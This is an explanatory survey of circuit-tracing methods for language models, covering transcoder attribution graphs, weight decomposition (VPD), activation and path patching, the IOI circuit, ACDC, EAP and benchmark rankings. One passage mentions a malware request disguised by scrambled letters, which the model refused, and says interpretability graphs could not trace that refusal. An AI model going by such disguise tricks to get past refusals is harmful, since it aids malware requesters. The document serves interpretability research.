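An edge still measures its source's contribution, which can differ from the effect of removing the source. Adding up the contributions from "hot" suggests that the logit would fall by 3 without it, 1 directly and 2 through "say cold". But if "say cold" has a threshold of 5, removing "hot" lowers its input from 6 to 4 and turns the feature off completely, so the logit falls by 7.

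### How well the replacement matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues worked with an 18-layer research model and with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

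A stricter test replaces the MLPs with the transcoder and leaves out the error nodes. In the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's in half the cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.

A graph's replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of ending at an error node. In the "hot" example, it would be 0.875 if the embeddings supply all the input to "hot" and "opposite". On a real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37. Their completeness was almost identical, at 0.80 and 0.78. Both graphs accounted for most of the input to each important node, but the per-layer graph's paths were longer, which gave errors more chances to enter.

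Ameisen and colleagues also found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than plain neurons. But their neuron baseline set every weakly active neuron to zero, while Arora and colleagues set neurons outside a circuit to their average values. This difference may be one reason neurons did so much better in the later study.

The replacement can closely match the model's activity and still reach its output in a different way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues removed features on 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. Some of this agreement is nearly automatic, because the experiments also held the attention weights fixed, which makes a direct edge almost certain to have its effect.

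They also made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for the next step in a computation than for a long chain of steps.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the same team applied the method to Haiku and estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, including the well-known ones about the capital of Texas and planning in verse, come from that quarter. Even the graphs for these examples captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

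### What the graph leaves out

In one example that worked, the 18-layer model continued "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for outputting that word's first letter, and from there to features for outputting "DAG". "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph can't show because the attention weights are fixed.

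For some prompts, this omission removes the whole explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Like information flow routes, the graph shows that the model copied the answer from earlier in the text, but not that it found the answer by matching on "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Interventions showed that three features for correct answers were crucial, apparently because they directed attention.

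Reconstruction errors also leave gaps in the graph. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to it ends there. When someone disguised a request for malware by scrambling its letters, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since a transcoder is likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs.

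The graph also contains only active features, although inactive ones can matter. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. A researcher who already suspects that they are involved can add them to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by pairing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair.

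A pruned graph may still be too detailed, since it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and several features can have the same role. In the acronym prompt, for instance, three different features responded to "Digital". Researchers use their judgment to merge such features by hand into "supernodes", and most published diagrams show these groups. In a set of 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all 12, so the features grouped under "say *during*" vary from prompt to prompt.

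### Adding attention to the graph

An attention score depends on two positions at once, so its causes come in pairs. If the stream at the current position is a sum of vectors a_i d_i, and the stream at an earlier position is a sum of vectors b_j g_j, the score between them is

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W_QK g_j)

Each term corresponds to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. For "Aunt Sally", a useful pair would be a feature for "Aunt" at the last word and one for "the previous word was *Aunt*" at "Sally". The difficulty is that a hundred active features at each position produce 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions.

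Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add the results to attribution graphs. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for small groups of directions in the space that queries and keys share. In large language models, they found groups that represent categories of meaning and groups that bind items together, and they could divide attention scores among these groups.

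A single computation may also be spread over several attention heads, in which case explaining each head separately is misleading. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes, describes a "multitoken transcoder" that addresses this. Each of its features combines the attention patterns of a layer's heads in its own way, so one feature can represent something that several heads do together. But the transcoder takes these patterns from the original model, so it doesn't explain why they arose.

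Researchers can also change the model before tracing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a finished model further to make its attention sparse, then draws attribution graphs for the resulting version of GPT-2. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present *HeadVis*, an interactive tool that gives researchers an overview of what a head in an unchanged model does across many texts.

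### Open tools

Anthropic released the interface for viewing its graphs but not its training code. The open-source library circuit-tracer computes and prunes the graphs and runs interventions on them. It requires a trained transcoder, and training one is the step that takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Training one with five million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours by their estimate.

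In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide a library for this step and connect it to circuit-tracer. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100s. They compressed the saved activity from about 20 terabytes to 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama, but their graphs still hold the attention patterns fixed.

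*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that take images as well as text, using per-layer transcoders. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) replaces the logit at the end of the graph with the score of a linear probe, which is the dot product of the stream with a direction that represents some concept. The graph then shows which features made the concept detectable, whether or not the concept was about to appear in the output.

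### Splitting the weights

A transcoder is a different kind of network from the MLP it imitates, and usually a much wider one, so it can learn a computation that the MLP doesn't perform. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid this by decomposing the weights themselves. Their method is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026. It writes each weight matrix as

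W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term U_cV_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of its input with V_c and writes the result along U_c. The last term, Δ, is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the subcomponents, and training keeps it small. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate pieces that the model stores in superposition.

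Countless sums of this kind give the same matrix. To choose among them, VPD looks for a sum in which only a few subcomponents are needed on any given text. A second network predicts a causal importance g for each subcomponent at each token position. A value of 0 means the model can do without the subcomponent there, and a value of 1 means the model needs it.

Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a number between its importance g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.3, for example, can be turned down to 30% of its strength but no further. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination. There are too many combinations to try them all, so VPD samples some at random and also runs an adversarial search for harmful ones, using gradient ascent to adjust the numbers step by step to change the output as much as possible.

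Removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would be a much weaker test. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both appear unimportant. VPD counts both as important because removing only one changes the logit by 3.

The stricter test also rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. A decomposition could have a separate piece for every training text that produces the right output for that text, and for each text mark all the other pieces as unimportant. It would reproduce the outputs perfectly but have no relation to how the model works. It fails the stricter test because the unimportant pieces can be partly switched on in any combination, and they then interfere with the output.

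### The 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever used and an average of 205 were needed at each token position.

The original model's loss on new text was 2.71 nats. The loss was 2.72 with all subcomponents but without Δ, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the few subcomponents that VPD selects preserve much of the model's behaviour but lose a good deal of what it learned later.

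The decomposition is also only partly robust to adversarial removals. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, and 25.3 after 160 steps. For comparison, setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives about 67. Complete robustness isn't the goal, because an extensive search can exploit random interference between pieces that normally do nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they think the method can achieve substantially more.

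They compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How much does the loss rise for a given number of active pieces? | Less with VPD, whether one counts pieces per matrix, pieces per MLP or active parameters |
| Does this hold when all methods train toward the same goal? | No, but VPD does better than transcoders on goals it wasn't trained for |
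| Can a language model find the one text that doesn't belong among a piece's examples? | About equally well for VPD and ordinary transcoders, if importances below 0.1 are ignored |
| Does a larger dictionary lead to more pieces in use? | Not with VPD (about 6,500–7,000 at four sizes), but almost in proportion with transcoders |

The first result partly reflects training, since VPD learns to preserve the model's final output while standard transcoders learn to imitate each layer. The last result is the strongest argument for VPD, because the number of nodes in a transcoder graph depends on the chosen dictionary size, while VPD seems to find a similar number of pieces regardless.

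VPD also works on attention matrices, where most of the pieces it finds span several heads. In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are active on almost every token, and together they direct attention to recent positions. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Several heads share this behaviour, although the layer has only one previous-token head by the usual standard.

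### Edges between subcomponents, and a traced pronoun

To draw a graph, Bushnaq and colleagues define the activation of a subcomponent as a_c = V_c · x, where x is the input to its matrix. The edge from subcomponent s to subcomponent t is

edge = (∂a_t / ∂a_s) × a_s × g_s

The derivative measures how much a_t would change if a_s changed slightly. During the backward pass, the calculation blocks every route through a third subcomponent, so only the direct effect remains. The factor g_s removes sources that don't matter on this prompt.

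A prompt typically involves hundreds of subcomponents, most of them for predictions at other positions. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore learn a new set of importances for one chosen prediction. On "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned this graph once with adversarial search and once without it, and then tested both versions:

| How the graph was pruned | Subcomponents | "Her", others turned down to their importance | "Her", others turned down at random | "Her", adversarial choice |
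|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial search | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without it | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The small graph is easy to read and has two paths. In one, subcomponents of the first MLP respond to "princess" and pass on information about femaleness, which the last attention layer carries to "lost". In the other, subcomponents of the third MLP detect that "lost" is a verb and raise the probability of an object pronoun. These are also the two strongest paths in the large graph. The full model's top prediction changed to "his" when the attention output subcomponent at the end of the first path was removed.

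"The prince lost" gives a similar large graph, with 95 of the same subcomponents at the same positions. Its small graph also has six subcomponents, but the ones that read "prince" aren't specifically male. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts male pronouns unless something marks the person as female.

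The model is more confident in "her" with only six pieces than with all its weights. This is a warning sign, because the six are enough to produce the word but not to suppress the paths that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that many published circuits may be too small for the same reason, because the searches that found them only checked that the circuit works when everything else is removed. The 150-piece graph is safer but incomplete, and nobody has explained most of its pieces. Its size depends on how heavily the pruning penalizes extra pieces and how hard the adversary searches, so different settings could give a different number for the same prediction.

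### What the edges mean in each graph

| | Transcoder attribution graph | VPD graph |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A learned feature at one token position | A piece of one weight matrix at one token position |
| Network described | A replacement built for one prompt | The original network, with its weights written as a sum |
| Edge | The source's exact contribution to the target's input in the replacement | An estimate from the slope at the current activity |
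| Effect on attention patterns | Left out | Included, but often underestimated |
| What stays unexplained | Error nodes | Δ and the pieces judged unimportant |

A transcoder edge is exact because everything that would make it inexact is either held fixed or contained in an error node. A VPD edge passes through the real network's nonlinear functions, which a slope describes accurately only for small changes. For instance, if a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, slightly changing the attention scores has almost no effect, so the edge is close to zero, even though removing the source completely could shift the head's attention to other tokens.

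VPD's edges can reach the queries and keys. Given "<u,v", the model closes the bracket with ">". In the graph, second-layer attention brings information about "<" to the position of "v", where it helps activate a third-layer query that directs attention to an opening bracket. An attribution graph with fixed attention could show that information came from "<", but not that the second-layer transfer helped cause the third-layer one.

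Even so, the VPD graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output. An edge records how strongly one piece influenced another on this prompt, but not the rule that determines how the second piece would respond to a different prompt.

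## Finding the edges a task needs by swapping activations

The traces described so far mostly estimate how much one part of a model contributes to another. To find out whether an answer depends on a connection, researchers change what the connection carries and run the model again. Usually they replace a unit's activation with its activation on a different prompt, which is called activation patching.

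### Clean and corrupted prompts

Activation patching needs a pair of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour. The corrupted prompt is as similar as possible but lacks the information that the behaviour depends on. For IOI, Wang and colleagues paired sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with versions that contain three unrelated names. In those versions no name repeats, so no answer stands out. The procedure takes three runs:

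1. Run the model on the clean prompt and measure the output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the activity of every unit.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite one unit's activity with the saved value. Everything after that unit is recomputed.

The unit's effect is the change in the output from the first run to the third. For IOI, the usual measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small. If patching a head lowers this average to 2, the head's effect is −1.56.

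One can also start from the corrupted prompt and restore one unit's clean activity. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that corrupting a unit ("noising") tests whether the model needs it, while restoring one ("denoising") tests whether it is enough. The two tests can give different results. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name. Corrupting one has no effect, because the other still works, but restoring either one brings the answer back. A graph built only by corrupting single units can therefore miss both members of a redundant pair. If the answer instead needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does nothing.

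### Patching a single edge

Patching a head changes the input of everything that reads from it, so the result doesn't show which of its outgoing edges matters. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one edge at a time. To test the edge from a head to the query of a later head:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activity.
2. Run the clean prompt with the earlier head at its corrupted activity and every other head at its clean activity, recomputing the MLPs. Record the query that the later head would form.
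3. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only that query with the recorded one, and let everything downstream respond. Measure the output.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks indirect routes through them but not through MLPs, so an edge in the IOI graph may represent an effect that passes through an MLP.

The automated methods below use a stricter definition, in which a route through an MLP counts as two edges. A unit's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so one can swap a single term:

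input to v = Σ (clean outputs of units whose edge to v stays) + Σ (corrupted outputs of units whose edge to v goes)

The same formula can remove any number of edges at once, which is how researchers run a finished circuit on its own.

### The IOI circuit, edge by edge

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backward. They first patched the edge from each head at the last word to the logits. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the model's preference for "Mary". These heads, which they call name movers, give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy what they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues took the stream at a name and passed it through a head's W_OV and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time for name movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

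Patching L10H7 or L11H10 instead raised the preference for "Mary". These heads, called negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's predictions and so avoids large losses when they are wrong.

The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Patching the edges into their queries picked out four heads, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). These attend from the last word to the second "John", and what they write turns the name movers away from "John". Their output carries two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in these heads' output from altered prompts:

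| Signal for which name is repeated | Logit difference, position signal intact | Logit difference, position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", while inverting only the name signal doesn't. The position seems to be relative, since adding text before the sentence made no difference.

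The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Patching the edges into their values revealed heads that are active at the second "John". Some attend to the first "John", and others are induction heads that attend to the word after it. Patching the induction heads' keys then revealed two previous-token heads, including L4H11, which also stood out in the weight-based graph.

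| Group | Heads | Attends to | Writes | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | First "John" | At the next word, that "John" came before it | Keys of induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | First "John" | At the second "John", where the first one was | S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | The word after the first "John" | At the second "John", where the first one was | S-inhibition heads |
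| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Second "John" | At the last word, which name to avoid and where | Queries of name movers |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "Mary" | At the last word, "Mary" | Logits |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | "Mary" | At the last word, the opposite of "Mary" | Logits |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Varies | Varies, often "Mary" | Logits |

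L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 have less clear attention patterns than the rest of their groups and act on the S-inhibition heads' keys instead of their values.

Together, the edges find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the one that remains. With all other heads at their average activity, these 26 heads keep 87% of the logit difference. But Wang and colleagues almost missed the backup heads when patching single edges. They found them only after removing all three name movers at once and seeing the logit difference fall by just 5%. The graph also has no MLPs, although the model can no longer do the task when every MLP after the first is removed.

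### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the full graph and visit its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, switch one incoming edge to its corrupted activity and run the model on all the prompts.
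3. If the KL divergence from the full model's output rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Continue until every incoming edge of every remaining node has had its turn.

Because removals are permanent, each test runs on a partly pruned model. If two edges are redundant with each other, the one tested first is removed, and the other then becomes necessary and stays. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of the tests affected their results.

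On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and all 68 were in the graph that researchers had found by hand. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, one run kept nine attention heads, all of them among the 26 that researchers had found by hand.

The method runs the model roughly once per edge. The IOI run took eight minutes on an A100 data-center chip, using a coarser graph that didn't separate queries, keys and values. Larger experiments that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

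### EAP: estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces these runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from u to v as

score = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the metric with respect to v's input)

The gradient measures how quickly the metric changes as each coordinate of v's input changes. Since that input is a sum, all the edges into v share the same gradient, and one backward pass gives the gradients for the whole graph. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score any number of edges. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest absolute scores.

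Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. EAP matched the known circuit better on two of them. But its scores estimated the true patching effects poorly, with an R² of only 0.27 on the third task, completing Python docstrings in a small model. EAP can evidently find many of the right edges without estimating their effects accurately.

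Gradient-based estimates can be wrong even for a single ReLU. Suppose its input is 2 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Its output falls from 2 to 0, a change of −2. The gradient at 2 is 1, so multiplying it by the change in input gives 1 × (−4) = −4, twice the true change. The estimate is wrong because the output stays flat once the input falls below 0, which the gradient at 2 doesn't reflect. If the prompts are swapped, the gradient at −2 is 0, so the estimate is 0 although the true change is 2, and EAP would miss the edge.

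### EAP-IG: averaging gradients along the way

Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient over the path between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × (−4) = −2, which is correct. Averaging over a few sample points gives an approximate answer. With samples at 2, 1.2, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.2, the average gradient is 0.6 and the estimate is −2.4.

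EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) has two versions. One moves the model's input embeddings step by step from one prompt to the other and averages the gradients at each edge. All the units change together along this path, so an edge's score still only approximates the effect of patching that edge alone. With the five steps that Mueller and colleagues used in MIB, this version takes about five times as much computation as EAP. The other version moves the activity at each layer separately, so the computation it needs also grows with the number of layers.

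In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the smallest plain EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the hand-found nodes still had a faithfulness of 0%. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's edge ranking overlapped heavily with the ranking from real patching, but its circuit performed much worse, probably because it lacked one crucial edge from the input to the first MLP. The EAP-IG circuit of the same size performed well.

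### RelP: replacing the gradient

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps EAP's formula and cost but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers and other networks. As the signal travels backward, special rules simplify the parts of the model where gradients are unreliable:

| Part of the model | RelP's rule |
|---|---|
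| Layer normalization | Treat the rescaling factor as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Smooth activation functions, such as GELU | Use output divided by input instead of the slope |
| Two signals multiplied together | Give each half the credit |

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared RelP with ordinary attribution patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with true patching effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were also large for the residual stream but smaller for attention heads. When they looked for circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M, RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps.

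The rules don't correct every error. In the ReLU example, the output divided by the input is 2/2 = 1 at the clean prompt, so RelP's estimate would also be −4. Users must also choose rules that suit the model's architecture.

### Learned edge masks

All of these scores treat edges separately, but the effect of removing two edges can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Learned masks consider many edges together. Each edge gets a number m between 0 and 1 and carries a mixture of its two activities:

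m × (clean activity) + (1 − m) × (corrupted activity)

Training adjusts the numbers for all edges at once to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the numbers toward 0. After training, the edges with high values form the circuit.

This takes a training run for each task and a lot of memory. Optimizing so many numbers can also produce a circuit the model doesn't have, as Drori showed with the nonsense rule for weight-sparse models. Conmy and colleagues saw a sign of the same problem in networks with scrambled weights, where a node-masking method was somewhat better than ACDC at making the networks appear to do the task.

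### Choosing the replacement

The replacement determines which information disappears when an edge goes, and therefore which edges appear to matter.

| Replacement | What disappears | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the edge carries, including any constant part | Can the model work without this connection at all? |
| Average over a set of prompts | Whatever varies within that set | Which connections carry information that changes from prompt to prompt? |
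| Activity on a paired prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Why "Mary" rather than "John"? |

Zero is an arbitrary value, and later units may depend on an edge's usual level of activity. A graph found by replacing activations with zeros can therefore include edges that only supply a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and used averages instead. They averaged over the three-name sentences because a name always repeats in ordinary IOI prompts. An average over ordinary prompts would preserve the information that a name repeats, which would hide the edges that carry it.

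Paired prompts also miss edges that carry only information the two prompts share. If the corrupted prompt only swaps Mary and John, one name still repeats, so swapping the activation on an edge that carries only the fact of repetition has no effect. Positions are usually identical too. When Conmy and colleagues worked with tiny transformers compiled from known programs, they had to scramble the position embeddings in the corrupted run to find edges that carried only positions.

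Even with that correction, ACDC recovered these compiled circuits perfectly only when it replaced activations with zeros. In GPT-2 small, though, it recovered the hand-found IOI edges better with paired prompts, scoring 0.87 against 0.54 with zeros, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That comparison is biased towards paired prompts, because Wang and colleagues had used the same kind of prompts to find the circuit.

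Because images have no words to swap, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (*Seeing Through Circuits*, 2026) cut the object, such as a zebra, out of a picture and had an image model fill the gap with plausible background.

### Choosing the metric and the threshold

A logit difference compares only two answers, while KL divergence measures any change in the output probabilities. When ACDC maximizes the logit difference, it removes the negative name mover heads, because the circuit scores higher without them. Conmy and colleagues never recovered these heads with this metric. Some of their IOI circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model, so those circuits were doing the task differently from the model.

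With KL divergence, removing a negative name mover counts as damage, and ACDC found these heads when the threshold was low enough. KL divergence also agreed better with the IOI edges found by hand (0.87, compared with 0.59 for the logit difference). KL divergence is the better choice for explaining the model's whole prediction, while a logit difference suits a question about two particular answers.

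Plain EAP can't use KL divergence, though. The unpatched model's divergence from itself is 0, the minimum, so the gradient there is 0 and every edge scores 0.

The threshold mostly controls the size of the graph. On the docstring task, ACDC kept 34 of 1,377 edges at τ = 0.095 and 258 at τ = 0.005. The smaller circuit's output was much further from the full model's, with a KL divergence of 1.2 compared with 0.33 for the larger circuit. On the IOI task, the threshold that included the negative name movers gave a graph of 443 edges, with many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't found. A low threshold is better for checking what the more readable graph from a high threshold leaves out.

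It may be best to compare graphs without setting a threshold. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) keeps a score for each of the more than 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B and compares the edge rankings across different kinds of addition problem.

### How the methods rank

MIB tests each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that the results don't depend on one threshold. It reports the average distance of faithfulness from 1, which rewards finding every edge with a strong effect, whether helpful or harmful. It also reports the average faithfulness, which rewards finding edges that help, even if the circuit then outperforms the model.

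The input version of EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, beat information flow routes on this benchmark. Mueller and colleagues rank it best on average across both scores. The table below gives the distance from 1, where lower is better, for the two models small enough to test every method on. In the last column, which covers the model with a known IOI circuit, higher is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
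|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP, average as replacement | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, input version | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, layer version | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, whole nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

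Actually patching each edge did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small, even though the other methods are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because the method was so slow that they used fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many at once. But learned masks, which do consider edges together, weren't the best either.

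Selecting whole nodes did poorly partly because the benchmark penalizes each node for all of its outgoing edges. The test's bias toward methods that use paired prompts also appears here. When activations were replaced with averages, EAP did much worse on IOI in GPT-2 small but was slightly better at finding the known circuit.

EAP-IG's advantage over plain EAP is less clear in a larger model. In Llama 3.1 8B, EAP was as good or better on four of five tasks, including the harder science questions (0.18, compared with 0.22 for the input version of EAP-IG, where lower is better). EAP is a sensible first choice when computing time is short, and researchers can then use real patching to check the edges it selects. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the edges EAP kept recovered the docstring circuit better than EAP alone.

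*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out edges whose scores varied between examples both worked particularly well in a competition based on MIB. Researchers still don't agree on the best score, and Li and Subramani found in 2026 that EAP-IG and RelP often select different units for the same task. The ranking of methods also depends on the test, such as whether it keeps only the selected edges or every edge that leaves a selected node.

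Greedy pruning is slow but can still be worthwhile. Żukowska and colleagues adapted ACDC to image classifiers and compared it with EAP and EAP-IG. To make pruning practical, they gave all the heads in a layer a single shared input node, which cut the number of edges by a factor of roughly the number of heads per layer. Their circuits preserved the models' classifications with up to ten times fewer edges than circuits from earlier methods. Pruning may do better because it tests each edge again after removing others, so it can drop edges that looked important only because their effects overlapped.

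## How the graph changes with the inputs used to extract it

Researchers extract a graph from particular prompts, often a few hundred that a program generates from a handful of sentence templates. A different contrast prompt, different wording or even another sample of prompts can lead to different edges. So one model can have several graphs for the same task, although names such as "the greater-than circuit" suggest there is only one.

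### The contrast prompt

To make corrupted prompts for the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the first year to 01, so that "from the year 1732 to the year 17" became "from the year 1701 to the year 17". Almost any two digits can correctly complete the new prompt, but Ferrando and Voita argue that the model still has to compare numbers because a few completions, such as 00, are wrong.

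One study traced information flow routes in GPT-2 small on ordinary greater-than prompts and on two kinds of contrast prompt, one using 01 and the other 00, and counted how often each head appeared in the routes. The heads that mattered on the ordinary prompts also mattered on the 01 prompts, so subtracting one set of counts from the other would hide the heads that do the task. These heads were less important on the 00 prompts, so the subtraction revealed them.

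Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching results depend on a subjective choice of template. Their evidence is indirect because they compared routes instead of patching with both contrasts. A head can contribute equally on two prompts while passing on "32" in one and "01" in the other. Counting how often the head is active would then show no difference, but swapping its activity between the prompts would still change the answer. This would explain how Hanna and colleagues found the greater-than heads by patching with 01.

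Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token embeddings instead of writing a second prompt, so they have to choose a noise strength. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied this strength from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. The selected edges changed with the noise strength, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2.

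### Word order and wording

In an IOI prompt, the right answer can be the first name ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to") or the second ("Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to"). Franco and colleagues built 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and these two name orders. They used ACC++ to trace a separate graph for each prompt that the model answered correctly. ACC++ needs no contrast prompt, so the choice of contrast prompt can't explain differences between the graphs. They grouped the graphs by how many edges they shared, counting two edges as the same only if they also used the same direction in the stream.

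In GPT-2 small, the graphs grouped cleanly by name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that mostly matched the wording. In Gemma 2 2B, they showed some separation by name order, but several groups mixed both orders and different wordings. How much the wording affects the graph therefore depends on the model.

The groups were clearest when the comparison included directions and least clear when it included only nodes. A list of heads can look stable across prompts even if the heads exchange different signals.

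In GPT-2 small, the signals reaching L9H9, a head that copies the right name, depend on the order of the names. Franco and colleagues took the most typical graph from each name order and added up the signals that reached each head. Many heads received similar signals in both graphs, and for L5H9 they were almost identical. But the signals reaching L9H9's query had a negative cosine similarity between the two graphs, and those reaching its key had a similarity near zero.

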